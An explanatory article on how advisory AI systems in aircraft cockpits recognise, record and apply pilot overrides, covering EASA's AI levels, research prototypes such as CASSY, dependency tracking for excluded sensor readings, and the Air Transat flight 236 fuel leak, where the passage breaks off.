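# Pilot Overrides and Shared Decisions with Advisory AI in Flight

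## What an advisory system does in flight, and who decides

An advisory system is flight-deck equipment that informs, warns or recommends but does not fly the aircraft. Airliners have carried such systems for decades. Terrain warning equipment compares the aircraft's path with a stored map of the ground and sounds an alarm when the two converge. Collision avoidance equipment tracks nearby aircraft by radio and tells the pilots to climb or descend. Engineers wrote each of the rules that these two systems follow. Manufacturers and researchers now want to add advisers that use artificial intelligence (AI), chiefly machine learning, in which software derives its behaviour from examples. These advisers could use more kinds of data and suggest whole courses of action, such as diverting to another airport.

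The pilot remains free to disagree with the system. In an override, the pilot sets aside something the system has concluded, recommended or relied on. In an adjustment, which is a smaller intervention, the pilot changes a setting the system works with, such as a threshold or a constraint. The system's response to an override affects safety. If it ignores the override, it keeps warning about a matter the pilot has already settled, but if it disregards too much, it may not alert the pilot to a danger they have not seen. Airlines use few AI advisers in flight, so most of the evidence comes from conventional alerting systems, accident investigations, research prototypes and simulator studies.

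### From sensor data to an alert

A runway overrun alert warns the crew that the aircraft may not stop before the end of the runway. Satellite and inertial sensors supply the aircraft's position, height and ground speed, and a database supplies the runway's location and length. The software uses these to model where the aircraft will touch down, how fast it will be moving and how much runway will be left. In its concept paper on machine learning (Issue 02, March 2024), the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) calls such a model a "situation representation" because it holds that AI systems do not have situation awareness.

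The software then predicts a stopping distance. In its simplest form this is

d = v² / (2a)

where v is the ground speed at touchdown and a is the average deceleration. Suppose, for illustration, that the aircraft touches down at 70 metres per second (about 136 knots) with 1,600 metres of runway ahead. With an assumed deceleration of 2.0 metres per second squared, for a dry surface, the predicted distance is 1,225 metres and the aircraft stops in time. With 1.5, for a wet surface, it is 1,633 metres and the aircraft runs off the end. So the alert depends on an assumption about the surface as much as on any measurement. A crew that has just heard from the aircraft ahead that braking is good may have better information than the software, and may reasonably override it.

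Any of these steps can use machine learning. In a landing guidance prototype from the company Daedalean, which EASA uses as a worked example, a neural network finds the corners of the runway in a camera image. The system then estimates the aircraft's position from those corners. The display shows an enlarged picture of the runway with the detected corners, so the pilot can check whether they are in the right place. When the image falls outside the conditions the network can handle, or the estimated uncertainty is high, the system disables its outputs.

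EASA uses a scheme from Parasuraman and colleagues (2000) that divides what automation can do into acquiring information, analysing it, making a decision and implementing an action. The runway alert acquires and analyses information. It also supports the decision if it calls for a go-around (abandoning the landing and climbing away), but the pilot always implements the action.

Equipment that moves the controls also takes over that last part. Boeing's experimental auto-taxi system, another of EASA's cases, receives the taxi clearance by radio, plans a route and shows it to the crew. Once the crew confirms the route, the system operates the thrust, nosewheel steering and brakes, and uses laser ranging to detect obstacles. The crew can override or disconnect it at any time, and disconnecting it clearly transfers steering to the pilot. Rejecting an advisory system's recommendation involves no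 such transfer, because the pilot is already directing the aircraft. The pilot can simply not follow the recommendation, and every assumption behind it stays in the software.

### The pilot in command

The law gives the final decision to the pilot in command. Annex 2 to the Chicago Convention, which contains the International Civil Aviation Organization's rules of the air, makes that pilot responsible for the operation of the aircraft "whether manipulating the controls or not" and grants "final authority as to the disposition of the aircraft". The United States rule, 14 CFR 91.3, likewise makes the pilot in command directly responsible for the aircraft's operation and the final authority over it. In an emergency that requires immediate action, it also lets the pilot deviate from the operating rules as far as the emergency demands, though the regulator may ask for a written report afterwards.

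Neither text makes this authority depend on what any equipment recommends. A captain who follows a recommendation remains responsible for the flight, even if the recommendation is bad. Final authority does have limits, though. When collision avoidance equipment calls for a climb or descent, European rules of the air require the pilot to comply at once, even against an air traffic controller's instruction, unless the pilot judges that doing so would endanger the aircraft.

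Authority is also separate from how the two pilots divide the work. The pilot flying controls the aircraft's path, by hand or through the autopilot. The pilot monitoring watches the path and the systems, usually handles the radio, and calls out deviations. Crews commonly swap these roles from one flight to the next, so the captain, who is normally the pilot in command, is often monitoring. An advisory system therefore has two users, who may disagree. If a first officer who is flying dismisses an alert that the captain wants to keep, the captain's view prevails.

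### Alert categories and alert errors

Certification rules for large aeroplanes rank alerts by urgency. Under 14 CFR 25.1322, a warning marks a condition that requires the crew's immediate awareness and immediate response. A caution requires immediate awareness and a later response. An advisory requires awareness and may require a later response. Warnings are red, cautions are amber or yellow, and advisories may be any colour except red or green. "Advisory" has a narrower meaning here than in "advisory system", which can issue alerts in all three categories. The "resolution advisory" of collision avoidance equipment ranks as a warning despite its name, because it requires an immediate manoeuvre.

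An alert threshold is the value at which the system raises an alert. In the runway example, it could be a minimum margin between the predicted stopping point and the end of the runway. A threshold of zero leaves no room for prediction error, so the system may fail to alert the crew before a real overrun, which is a missed alert. A threshold of 400 metres triggers an alert for the dry-runway landing above, which has 375 metres to spare. This is a nuisance alert, meaning that it follows the system's rule but is unneeded in the situation. A false alert reports a condition that does not exist, as when the software assumes a wet runway and predicts an overrun, but the runway is dry. A larger margin reduces missed alerts but increases unneeded ones, and changing the margin does not correct a wrong assumption.

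The trade-off is harder when the danger is rare. In an invented example, one landing in 10,000 is heading for an overrun, and a system catches 99 per cent of these while raising a false alert on 0.1 per cent of the others. In a million landings, it raises 99 true alerts and about 1,000 false ones. A pilot who overrode every alert would be right about ten times in eleven, but would also dismiss the 99 true alerts that the airline installed the system to provide. A high rate of overrides therefore does not by itself prove that either the pilots or the system are performing badly.

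### EASA's levels of AI

EASA classifies AI systems by how far they decide and act for the user. It defines authority as the ability to make decisions without the other member's approval. In the table below, the radio, landing and co-pilot examples come from the concept paper. The Level 1A example applies EASA's definition to visual traffic detection, which Waller's *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap* lists among current airborne uses.

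| Level | What the system does | Pilot's authority | Cockpit example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1A, human augmentation | Supports the acquisition and analysis of information | Full | A camera system that marks nearby traffic on a display |
| 1B, human assistance | Supports the choice between options | Full | Software that picks a radio frequency out of a controller's message and proposes it for the pilot to check |
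| 2A, human-AI cooperation | Decides under the pilot's direction and acts automatically | Full | An automatic landing that the pilot can break off, or automatic configuration of the aircraft for the approach |
| 2B, human-AI collaboration | Takes some decisions and actions itself under supervision | Partial | A virtual co-pilot that shares tasks with the pilot in a reduced crew |

In cooperation, as EASA defines it, the system helps the user reach the user's own goal. Tasks are divided in advance, and the two don't need a shared understanding of the situation. In collaboration, the human and the system work towards a shared goal, share their understanding of the situation and can reallocate tasks during the flight. Communication is central to collaboration but secondary in cooperation. In the concept paper's example of a collaborative descent, the system manages speed with throttle and airbrakes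 while the pilot manages attitude and trim.

The boundary between Levels 1 and 2 is less clear than the table suggests. EASA states that the user alone implements the chosen action at Level 1B, but adds in a note that some Level 1 systems may act automatically. In its radio example, the pilot may tune the proposed frequency by hand, or the software may load it once the pilot accepts. EASA says only that the two versions need different levels of assessment.

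Systems that only inform, warn or recommend belong at EASA's Level 1. But an adviser that revises its proposals after an override and works out the next decision with the pilot needs much of what EASA describes under Level 2B, above all communication and a shared view of the situation. The levels measure a system's authority, and a system with none can still need to work well with the pilot.

Level 2B is also the level that pilots' representatives object to. In Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, an article on EASA's proposed rules, the European Cockpit Association insists that humans must remain the sole decision-makers and warns against giving AI even limited operational authority in safety-critical settings. EASA replies in effect that the user at Level 2 keeps full oversight, can override at any time and remains accountable. They disagree over whether a right to intervene amounts to deciding.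 It may if the pilot has the time and information to use that right, but the pilot may have neither during a short final approach.

The 2026 texts keep the main distinctions. In a September paper for Asia-Pacific aviation authorities, EASA (2026) describes Level 1 as "AI augmentation and assistance" and Level 2 as "human-AI cooperation or collaboration". It adds a Level 0 for software that gathers and analyses information without direct contact with a user or any link to a decision. The paper does not list sub-levels. According to mefby's *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), a personal blog's reading of the proposed Issue 03 of the concept paper, Level 2A is still cooperation and Level 2B is still collaboration. The wording could still change because EASA (2026) released the proposed issue in June for comments until 12 August, and binding rules are still in preparation.

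### What is in service in 2026

Most AI in commercial aviation works on the ground. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *How AI is already changing commercial aviation* describes its use in flight planning, dispatch, maintenance and aircraft inspection, and finds none in flight-critical decisions. Dispatchers also use AI tools to find new routes for flights already in the air, so a crew may receive a suggestion that software helped to produce, but it comes through a dispatcher who can explain it.

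Advisory AI has been slower to reach the flight deck than its backers expected. In *EASA Gears Up For First Level 1 AI Certification Next Year*, Dubois (2024) reported that EASA's AI programme manager said the agency's framework would allow a Level 1 system to be certified in 2025. *EASA Closes In On First AI System Certifications*, also by Dubois, named runway overrun alerting as a likely first application and traffic detection as the next. In its September 2026 paper, EASA still describes AI assistance to aircrew as something the industry is exploring, and names no certified cockpit product.

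Advisers that help with whole decisions are further from service. Ryan (2026) reports in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* that FOR-DEC AI was one of ten finalists in a competition at EASA's September conference. Its maker, Kairós Aeroespacial, designed it to help crews organise information, compare options and identify uncertainty, and says that the pilot remains the decision-maker. Being a finalist is little evidence of how the system performs when a crew disagrees with it. Researchers have also tried diversion advisers with pilots in simulators. EASA labels the Level 2B virtual co-pilot a "virtual use case". Halldale quotes a flight school's head of training as saying that EASA expects no approval of Level 2 systems before 2035, though this is his account of the agency's view.

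### What an override requires of the system

Suppose the crew in the runway example rejects the assumption that the surface is wet. The system has to register that the crew has rejected only this assumption, not the runway length or the alert as a whole. It then has to remove the wet-surface figure from the reasoning behind its alerts. Silencing the alarm would not do this, because the system would keep making the same prediction.

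The system also has to keep checking the risks that remain after the override. Even on a dry runway, with the same 1,600 metres ahead, the aircraft overruns if it touches down faster than 80 metres per second, so the system should still alert the crew to speed and wind. Finally, it has to share the next decision. If the margin shrinks again, the crew must choose between landing and going around, and the system should offer what it can still calculate without bringing back the assumption they rejected. All of this depends on interpreting the override correctly at the start. If the software treats the rejection of one assumption as a dismissal of the whole alert, it stops checking for an overrun that excessive speed could still cause.

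## How the system recognises and records an override

### What a pilot can override

A pilot who disagrees with an advisory system may be rejecting its recommendation, a fact it relies on, a threshold, its guess about the crew's goal, the way it divides the tasks, or the whole function. Each kind of disagreement requires a different change to the software. In the table, which uses the earlier example of a wet-runway landing with a predicted overrun of 33 metres, the system is assumed to recommend a go-around.

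| What the pilot overrides | Example | What the system changes | What it leaves alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendation | The crew declines the go-around | Withdraws the proposal and marks it as rejected | The predicted overrun and the alert about it |
| Fact or sensor reading | The surface is dry, not wet | Stops using the wet-surface figure and takes the crew's figure if they give one | Speed, position, runway length and a stored copy of the old figure |
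| Threshold or constraint | A margin of 300 metres is enough, not 400 | The value that triggers the alert | The predicted stopping distance |
| Inferred goal | The crew is practising an approach and will not touch down | The goal, with the tasks and displays that follow from it | Measurements and thresholds |
| Division of tasks | The first officer, not the system, will check the runway condition | Who does the task | The alerts that use the result |
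| Whole function | The crew switches off overrun alerting | Stops every alert from that function and shows that it is off | All other functions |

A rejected recommendation gives the software the least information. EASA wants a system to be able to "process and act upon a proposal rejection", but the crew may decline a go-around because they doubt the prediction, or because they accept it and prefer another remedy. The rejection alone doesn't show which reason applies, so the alert has to stay on.

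If the software misclassifies an override, it can do harm even though the alert stops. Suppose the crew reports a dry surface, and the software lowers its threshold until the alert stops. It now allows a predicted overrun of 33 metres but still uses the wet-surface figure in its calculations. The alert returns when the expected touchdown speed rises above 70 metres per second, although the runway is long enough for speeds up to 80 on a dry surface. If the next runway is wet, the software will also give no alert for a predicted overrun of up to 33 metres.

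The pilot and the system can change how they divide tasks for a single job or for hours. In EASA's examples, a pilot tells the system to take over communications for the rest of the flight, or asks it to run a single check while the pilot is busy on the radio. The crew also needs to see who has which task. The German Aerospace Center (DLR, 2025) tested a display that lists pending tasks and shows whether the pilot or the assistant should take each one. Initial results suggest that such a display can support work in the cockpit.

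### Switches, touchscreens and speech

Pilots can enter an override explicitly with a switch, on a touchscreen or by speaking. A switch has one fixed meaning, so the software has nothing to interpret. But a flight deck has room for only a few more switches, so they are better used to override whole functions than single assumptions. On a touchscreen, the pilot can touch the wet-surface figure to identify what the override refers to, but this requires a free hand and a look away from the runway. Speech leaves the hands and eyes free, but pilots talk in shorthand, which the software has to interpret.

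Fighter pilots preferred speech in a simulator study by Olson and Lynch, published in the workshop volume *The Human-Electronic Crew* (Taylor and Reising, eds., 1995). Other experienced fighter pilots played the electronic crew member. A typical ten-minute mission produced 600 exchanges, 500 of them through the simulated voice control. The pilots also wanted an easy way to remove information they had finished with. Olson and Lynch found this hard to provide when several displays were open, because the pilot had to specify which one to remove. An override poses the same problem because it must identify one item among many. The human stand-ins could interpret ambiguous requests and notice misunderstandings, so speech was probably easier to use in the study than it would be with software.

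A pilot can also state a goal directly, so the software does not have to infer it. *Optimizing Decision Making in Aviation*, by Hentati, Letouze and colleagues, describes a mock-up of a rerouting assistant from the European HAIKU project. The pilot ranks passenger comfort, airline profitability and "pilot cognitive comfort" on a triangle, and the assistant proposes routes to match. Safety appears as a grey bar fixed at 100 per cent, so the pilot cannot reduce it in favour of another goal. Six airline pilots worked through the mock-up while thinking aloud. They understood passenger comfort and profitability well but had trouble with cognitive comfort. Even a stated goal can lead to unsuitable proposals if pilots and designers understand it differently.

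### How CASSY told intentions from errors

Sometimes the pilot departs from the plan without entering anything into the system. The software then has to infer whether the pilot has changed the plan or made a mistake. The Cockpit Assistant System (CASSY), a German research prototype for civil instrument flight, attempted this in the early 1990s. Researchers at the Universität der Bundeswehr München developed CASSY with Dornier, and Gerlach and Onken of the university describe the method in Taylor and Reising's volume.

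CASSY drew up a flight plan, which the crew accepted or modified. From this plan and a model of crew behaviour, it worked out what the crew should do on the current leg, with tolerances for values such as altitude, speed and heading. It then inferred the crew's actual behaviour from the aircraft data. When a value went outside its tolerance, CASSY compared the behaviour with a set of intent hypotheses, which were patterns typical of deliberate manoeuvres such as a missed approach or a detour around a thunderstorm. If a pattern matched, CASSY treated the deviation as intended and offered support, for example by replanning the flight. Otherwise it treated the deviation as an error and gave the crew a hint or a warning.

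Many deviations begin with an instruction from air traffic control. Aircraft had no data link to pass these instructions to CASSY, so its speech recogniser picked them up from the pilot's spoken acknowledgement. CASSY could then update the plan and would not treat a turn ordered by the controller as an error.

The method's accuracy depends on its set of patterns. The system mistakes a deliberate manoeuvre for an error if the designers left that manoeuvre out of the set. It also mistakes an error for a decision when the error resembles a listed manoeuvre. For example, if a crew drifts off course near a storm, the system could send a new flight plan when the crew needed a warning.

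In June 1994 the developers tested CASSY during eleven hours of flight in a DLR research aircraft. The flights went from Braunschweig to Frankfurt, Hamburg and Hannover, with a missed approach at each airport before the return. CASSY detected pilot errors, some of them deliberate. Gerlach and Onken report that wrong warnings were infrequent and never critical, but they give no count. The missed approach was already on the list of manoeuvres CASSY could recognise, so the flights are weak evidence of how it would have handled an unlisted one. The CAA, Britain's aviation regulator, described CASSY as a technology demonstrator.

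### How the Rotorcraft Pilot's Associate showed its guess

The US Army's Rotorcraft Pilot's Associate also inferred what the crew was doing, but it displayed its inference and let them correct it. *User Acceptance of an Intelligent User Interface* (Miller, 1999) describes this five-year, $80 million research programme for a two-pilot attack and scout helicopter.

The software held a network of the tasks the crew could perform and matched their actions against templates. Evasive manoeuvres, weapon movements and radio calls could together indicate small-arms fire that no sensor had detected. The software would then activate a task called Actions on Contact and rearrange the displays. It generally replaced navigation symbols with threat symbols and zoomed the map in on the threat. If the software activated this task wrongly, the crew could lose navigation information they still needed.

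Four small illuminated buttons on each pilot's instrument panel showed, in words, the system's guess at the mission context and the highest-priority task of the pilot, the copilot and the associate itself. A pilot could press a button to reject an inferred task and enter another. The software modelled the aircraft and the battlefield separately, so a crew could correct the task without erasing a threat that the sensors had found.

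Eight pilots in four crews tried the system in Boeing's full-mission simulator in February and March 1998, after an average of 10.8 hours of simulator training and 13.9 hours in the classroom. Each crew flew 14 scenarios of 20 to 50 minutes and four full missions of 1 to 1.5 hours. Crews used the associate in half of the scenarios and half of the missions, and advanced conventional automation alone in the rest. The simulator inferred the crew's intent for only one task, Actions on Contact.

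The pilots rated how often the software activated the task, on a scale from 1 to 5. They gave 4.15, roughly "frequently", for activating it when appropriate, and 2.40, between "seldom" and "now and then", for activating it when they meant to continue past the threat. These ratings record the pilots' impressions, and Miller does not report how many times the software guessed wrong. He does note that it needed to get better at distinguishing a deliberate attack from a reaction to an unexpected threat.

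The buttons scored between 4.0 and 4.4 out of 5 for usefulness, although some pilots complained of too little training with them. The pilots could switch off any of the display functions, but all eight kept every function on throughout their missions. Miller suggests that the buttons and the system's predictability may have made pilots more willing to tolerate wrong guesses. This is unconfirmed because the trial did not compare the associate with and without the buttons.

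Both prototypes suggest that an inferred override should carry less weight than an explicit one. Asking the pilot about every guess would add work at the busiest moments, so the software can reasonably rearrange a display based on a guess if the pilot can see the guess and reverse it at once. It should get the pilot's confirmation before removing a fact from the reasoning behind a warning.

### Misheard and misunderstood speech

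Speech input can fail because the recogniser misidentifies the words, or because the software applies correctly recognised words to the wrong item. Older aviation tests measured only word recognition. *Speech as a pilot input medium* describes a recogniser on a PDP-11/10 minicomputer that identified 99.9 per cent of spoken digits correctly, as long as the speaker left quarter-second gaps between words. Flight International reported 98.5 per cent word recognition in noise and vibration representative of a Lynx helicopter cockpit. That result came from Britain's Defence Evaluation and Research Agency, which the government broke up in 2001, so it is at least 25 years old.

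Even at 98.5 per cent accuracy per word, roughly one five-word command in fourteen would contain an error. This assumes that errors are independent, so that the chance of all five words being correct is 0.985⁵, or about 93 per cent.

Neither figure can be used as the error rate of a current assistant, particularly one that uses a language model to interpret free speech. Recent studies have also covered other questions, such as how an assistant affects situational awareness and workload, which DLR (2025) studied in autumn 2025 by having 21 commercial pilots try a digital cockpit assistant called AIR-DA in a simulator. For overrides, the most useful measure would be how often the system records something other than what the pilot meant. Researchers could find this by comparing each record with the pilot's own account after the flight.

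The minicomputer recogniser had an adjustable uncertainty threshold, so it rejected an utterance when the risk of misclassifying it was high. Such a threshold would suit overrides well. If an advisory system rejects a valid override, the pilot has to repeat it, but if it accepts a wrong one, it may remove a warning that the crew needs. The threshold should therefore be stricter for commands that remove something than for commands that restore it.

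EASA deals with spoken natural language in objectives HF-10 to HF-13 of its concept paper. It separates misunderstanding, in which the listener fails to recover the literal meaning, from misinterpretation, in which the listener fills in unstated parts in a way the speaker did not intend. The objectives ask for these abilities:

- **HF-10:** The system processes the user's requests, responses and reactions, and acknowledges what the user intends. EASA adds that users should easily be able to detect a wrong interpretation by the system.
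- **HF-11:** The system notifies users that they may have misunderstood the information. To do this, it monitors their replies and their use of the controls.
- **HF-12:** The system identifies a possible misinterpretation by the user. Signs include repeated requests within a short time and corrections soon after an action.
- **HF-13:** The system resolves a confirmed problem, for example by asking a question, repeating the message with emphasis on the disputed part, or adding a visual cue.

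In an override, the risk that the system misinterprets the pilot is greater than the risk that the pilot misunderstands the system. Of the four objectives, only HF-10 addresses the greater risk directly, while HF-11 and HF-12 are mainly about the pilot's misunderstandings. The signs that EASA lists under HF-12 still help, because a pilot who repeats a command or quickly reverses its effect may be reacting to the system's mistake.

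EASA also describes a "spoken procedural language" in which the parameter, its value and any qualifier come in a fixed order. In the runway example, the pilot might say "surface, dry, this landing". This leaves less to interpret, but pilots have to remember the commands and their word order. EASA's advice on when to use it is not quite consistent. Under HF-23, the system should change from natural to procedural language when performance degrades. Under HF-21, EASA says that procedural language is no alternative when noise or a stressed voice is the cause, and fixed wording does not make words easier to hear. When speech fails altogether, EASA expects another means of input and considers a mute function insufficient.

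### From "ignore that" to a confirmed record

Suppose the aircraft is approaching the 1,600-metre runway. The display shows the overrun alert, the go-around recommendation and the wet-surface figure, and the system has just announced a crosswind. The crew hears from the aircraft ahead that braking is good, and the captain says, "Ignore that."

The software first has to establish whether the captain was speaking to it or to the first officer. A push-to-talk button for the assistant would settle this. It then has to establish what "that" refers to. The crosswind is the most recent item, but the captain could also mean the surface figure, the recommendation or the whole alert. If the software has no access to the braking report, it can't determine which, so it should ask a short question such as "Crosswind or overrun?" The captain answers, "Overrun, the surface is dry."

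The system now reads the override back. A useful read-back states the system's interpretation and its effect: "Dry surface for this landing. Speed and wind checks stay on. Confirm?" Repeating only "ignoring that" would show the captain that the system had detected the words, but not what it was about to do. Until the captain confirms, the system keeps the wet-surface figure in its calculation. It may mute the alert for a few seconds so that the pilots can talk. If nobody answers, the proposed override lapses.

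Once the captain has confirmed, the system creates a record that tells the alert logic which figure to exclude.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| What | Surface assumption changed from wet (1.5 metres per second squared) to dry (2.0) |
| By whom | Captain, by voice, with spoken confirmation |
| Why, if stated | Not stated |
| Scope | Overrun prediction for this runway |
| Start | Time of the confirmation |
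| Expiry | End of this landing, or a go-around |
| How to undo it | Touch the surface figure or say "restore surface", which brings back the wet value |

The reason stays blank because the captain did not mention the braking report. If the software supplied a plausible reason, the first officer or an investigator might later mistake it for the captain's. The expiry matters most after a go-around, since rain may have reached the runway by the time the aircraft returns. Both pilots should be able to see every override in force, just as the Rotorcraft Pilot's Associate displayed the tasks it inferred.

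At 70 metres per second, the aircraft covers 350 metres during five seconds of this dialogue. Close to the ground, it may be better for the system to ask nothing and leave its reasoning unchanged, because the pilots can disregard an alert without the system's agreement.

### Accidental and conflicting inputs

The system may register an override the pilot did not intend, for example when a hand brushes a touchscreen in turbulence or the microphone picks up a remark meant for someone else. The European certification specification CS 25.1302, which EASA cites, requires equipment to let the crew manage foreseeable errors as far as practicable. For gesture input, EASA asks that the system ignore unintentional movements and let the user correct or cancel an entry. Advisory systems could apply the same principle to touch and speech. If every entry needed confirmation, the crew would lose time on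 trivial ones. A pilot who dismisses a recommendation by accident can restore it with an undo command. But an entry that excludes a fact or switches off a function should require confirmation, because the crew may not notice when a warning fails to appear.

Two pilots can also give conflicting inputs. Suppose the captain asks for the dry-surface figure, and the first officer, who has seen standing water, says "wet" before the captain has confirmed the read-back. If the software just used the latest input, one pilot might believe a figure was in use when it was not. The system should show both entries with each pilot's name and ask the captain to choose. Until the captain does, it should keep the wet figure, because an unneeded alert does less harm than failing to warn of an overrun. If the captain has already confirmed the dry figure, that decision stands, but the system should still show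 the first officer's objection.

This rule depends on which pilot is in command. The software cannot infer this from who is flying, so the crew must enter it before departure. Separate microphones can then identify who is speaking. Either pilot could make an entry on a touchscreen between the seats, so the record should attribute it to the crew unless one of them identifies themselves.

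## Removing the overridden element from the alert logic

A confirmed override identifies the item the crew has rejected. The system then has to stop relying on that item everywhere, including in alerts that have not sounded yet.

### A fuel alert with one disputed reading

Suppose an aircraft departed with 8,000 kg of fuel. The flow meters show that 3,000 kg has gone to the engines, so 5,000 kg should remain, but the tank sensors show only 4,200 kg. The rest of the flight needs 4,600 kg, so the system raises a low-fuel alert. The pilot concludes that a tank sensor is faulty.

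The pilot could respond in three ways. Suppression silences the sound or light, but the system still uses 4,200 kg as the fuel on board and may keep recommending a diversion. Exclusion removes the tank reading from the logic. The system then uses the 5,000 kg from the flow meters, and the alert disappears because it depended on the tank reading. Inhibition switches off all fuel alerts, including any that don't rely on the tank reading.

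If a stronger headwind later raises the fuel needed to 5,100 kg, the flight is short of fuel even by the pilot's own figure. The table assumes a system that sounds an alert only when the condition begins.

| Pilot's act | Fuel figure in use | Response when the flight needs 5,100 kg |
|---|---|---|
| Suppression | 4,200 kg | No new sound, because the silenced alert is still active |
| Exclusion | 5,000 kg | A new alert for a shortage of 100 kg |
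| Inhibition | None | No alert |

The emergency cancel button on Airbus aircraft is an example of suppression in airline service. It is part of the Electronic Centralised Aircraft Monitor (ECAM), which displays alerts and the procedures for handling them. According to FlyByWire Simulations' *ECAM control*, documentation for a simulated Airbus, the button silences warnings and cancels cautions for the rest of the flight. AviationHunt's *A320 ECAM Control Panel* also describes it as silencing warnings. The crew can still see cancelled cautions, which the status page lists in white, as FlyByWire Simulations' *ECAM STS page* shows. Holding the recall button for three seconds restores the cautions.

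An advisory system could usefully copy the list and the recall button. But emergency cancel acts only on the alert, so the crew cannot use it to say which underlying reading they distrust. If they cancel a caution because a sensor is faulty, they may get no new caution when the condition really occurs an hour later.

### Dependency records and truth maintenance

To exclude a reading, the software needs a dependency record, which lists the inputs and assumptions behind each alert or recommendation. In the 1970s and 1980s, researchers developed ways to keep such records, called truth maintenance.

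*A Truth Maintenance System* (Doyle, 1979) describes a program that stores the reasons for each of its beliefs. A reason can require that some beliefs hold and that others do not. The program can therefore assume that a tank sensor works unless it has evidence of a fault. When the pilot declares a fault, this assumption loses its support. The program labels it "out" and rechecks every conclusion that relied on it, directly or indirectly. A conclusion with another valid reason stays "in". The program keeps the beliefs it labels "out", so it can restore them if the pilot withdraws the override.

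*An Assumption-based TMS* (de Kleer, 1986) describes a program that attaches to each conclusion the smallest sets of assumptions sufficient to produce it. When an assumption is excluded, the conclusion still holds if at least one of its sets does not contain that assumption. This makes it quick to compare what follows with and without the tank reading, but the number of sets can grow very fast. Twenty assumptions have more than a million possible combinations, although the program needs to store only the smallest sufficient ones. An adviser can limit the number by tracking only the items that a pilot can override.

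The fuel case gives this record:

| Conclusion | What it rests on | After the pilot excludes the tank reading |
|---|---|---|
| 4,200 kg remains | Tank sensors correct | Withdrawn |
| The flight is 400 kg short | Tank sensors correct; 4,600 kg needed | Withdrawn, with the low-fuel alert |
| The engines have burned 3,000 kg | Flow meters correct | Kept |
| 5,000 kg remains | Departure fuel and flow meters correct; no leak | Downgraded, because no measurement now checks it |
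| 800 kg has leaked | Departure fuel, flow meters and tank sensors all correct | Withdrawn, and the system can no longer detect a leak |

Before the override, the system relied on four assumptions that could not all be true: the departure figure, the flow meters and the tank sensors are all correct, and there is no leak. De Kleer's program stores such a combination as a contradiction. The pilot resolves it by rejecting the tank sensors. The other three assumptions are then consistent, but only because the pilot has removed the one measurement that could have revealed a leak.

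### The exclusion algorithm

With a dependency record, the software can carry out the exclusion in five steps:

1. Mark the element as excluded. Keep its value in storage, so that the pilot can restore it and investigators can find it, but stop every rule from using it.
2. Find every conclusion that depends on the element, directly or through intermediate results.
3. Recompute each of those conclusions from the remaining evidence.
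4. Keep a conclusion if the remaining evidence supports it as well as before, downgrade it if the support is weaker, and withdraw it if there is none.
5. Tell the pilot what has changed, including any danger that the system can no longer detect.

The search in step 2 has to go beyond fuel alerts, because many calculations use the aircraft's weight, which includes the fuel. If the system took the fuel quantity from the tank sensors, its weight estimate is 800 kg lower than the pilot's fuel figure implies. For a 60,000 kg aircraft with an approach speed of 135 knots, this changes the correct speed by just under one knot. The effect is small, but the software would be using 5,000 kg in one place and 4,200 kg in another, and other calculations might be more sensitive to the difference.

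Some dependencies are harder to find. Suppose the software has been correcting the flow meters against the tank sensors. If the sensors are faulty, the figure of 3,000 kg burned may also be wrong, although it appears to come from separate equipment. The dependency record has to include such corrections, or step 3 will reintroduce the rejected reading.

Downgrading means presenting a conclusion as less certain, for example by labelling the figure as an estimate or widening its margin of error. If the flow meters are accurate to 1 per cent, they could be wrong by 30 kg, much less than the 400 kg the flight has to spare. But a margin of 30 kg would mislead the pilot, because it covers meter errors but not fuel that leaks out before reaching the engines.

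The software can run steps 2 to 4 as a trial before the pilot confirms the override. The read-back can then list the consequences while it is still easy for the pilot to decide against the change: "Exclude tank reading. Low-fuel alert will clear. Leak detection will be lost. Confirm?"

### How likely is a leak?

The gap of 800 kg has at least two possible explanations. Suppose that the chance of a sensor fault on a flight is 1 in 10,000 and the chance of a leak is 1 in 100,000. Suppose also that each is equally likely to produce such a gap, that they do not occur together and that nothing else could explain it. By Bayes' rule, the probability of a leak is

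P(leak | gap) = 0.00001 / (0.00001 + 0.0001) = 1/11, or about 9 per cent.

The odds are therefore ten to one that the pilot is right. But the gap has raised the probability of a leak about 9,000-fold. If the software simply deletes the tank reading, it also loses the gap, and its probability for a leak drops back to 1 in 100,000.

Whether that drop is justified depends on why the pilot rejected the sensor. If the gap was the only reason, the pilot has chosen the likelier explanation without ruling out the other, and the probability of a leak is still 9 per cent. If the sensor has also failed a self-test, the pilot has separate evidence. If a failed test is, say, 100 times as likely with a faulty sensor as with a working one, the probability of a leak falls to about 0.1 per cent. A short question about the reason may be worth the pilot's time here, even if most overrides don't need one.

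Displaying "leak probability 9 per cent" would be falsely precise, because the figure depends heavily on how common leaks are. It would be about 1 per cent if leaks were ten times rarer, and 50 per cent if they were as common as sensor faults. The system can instead display a message that is true whatever the rates are: "Tank reading excluded. Fuel 5,000 by flow meters. No leak detection." If there is a leak, the aircraft is already 400 kg short, and the display will keep showing a surplus while the tanks empty.

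The system should give this message when it makes the exclusion and keep a small reminder on the display. It should not repeat the leak alert based on the reading the pilot rejected, although new evidence could justify a new alert.

### Air Transat flight 236

The crew of Air Transat flight 236 faced a similar gap on 24 August 2001 and attributed it to a computer fault. Portugal's accident investigation agency, GPIAA, reconstructed the flight in *All Engines-out Landing Due to Fuel Exhaustion* (2004). The Airbus A330 was flying from Toronto to Lisbon with 306 people on board when a fuel tube in the right engine began to leak at 04:38. Technicians had fitted mismatched parts during an engine change a week earlier, and a hydraulic line was pressing hard against the tube.

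ECAM did not monitor for leaks. Instead, the airline's procedures told pilots to add the fuel on board to the fuel used at each waypoint and compare the total with the fuel at departure. This is the same sum as in the invented case, but the crew had to do it. The check at 04:58 showed nothing unusual. ECAM's first fuel advisory came at 05:33, when the aircraft had already lost 6.65 tonnes of fuel, and it reported only an imbalance between the wing tanks.

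The captain corrected the imbalance from memory. He opened the crossfeed valve, which connects the two sides of the fuel system, and switched off the right-hand pumps, so the left tanks now supplied both engines and the leak. He overlooked a note in the written procedure with instructions to use the fuel leak checklist for a suspected leak.

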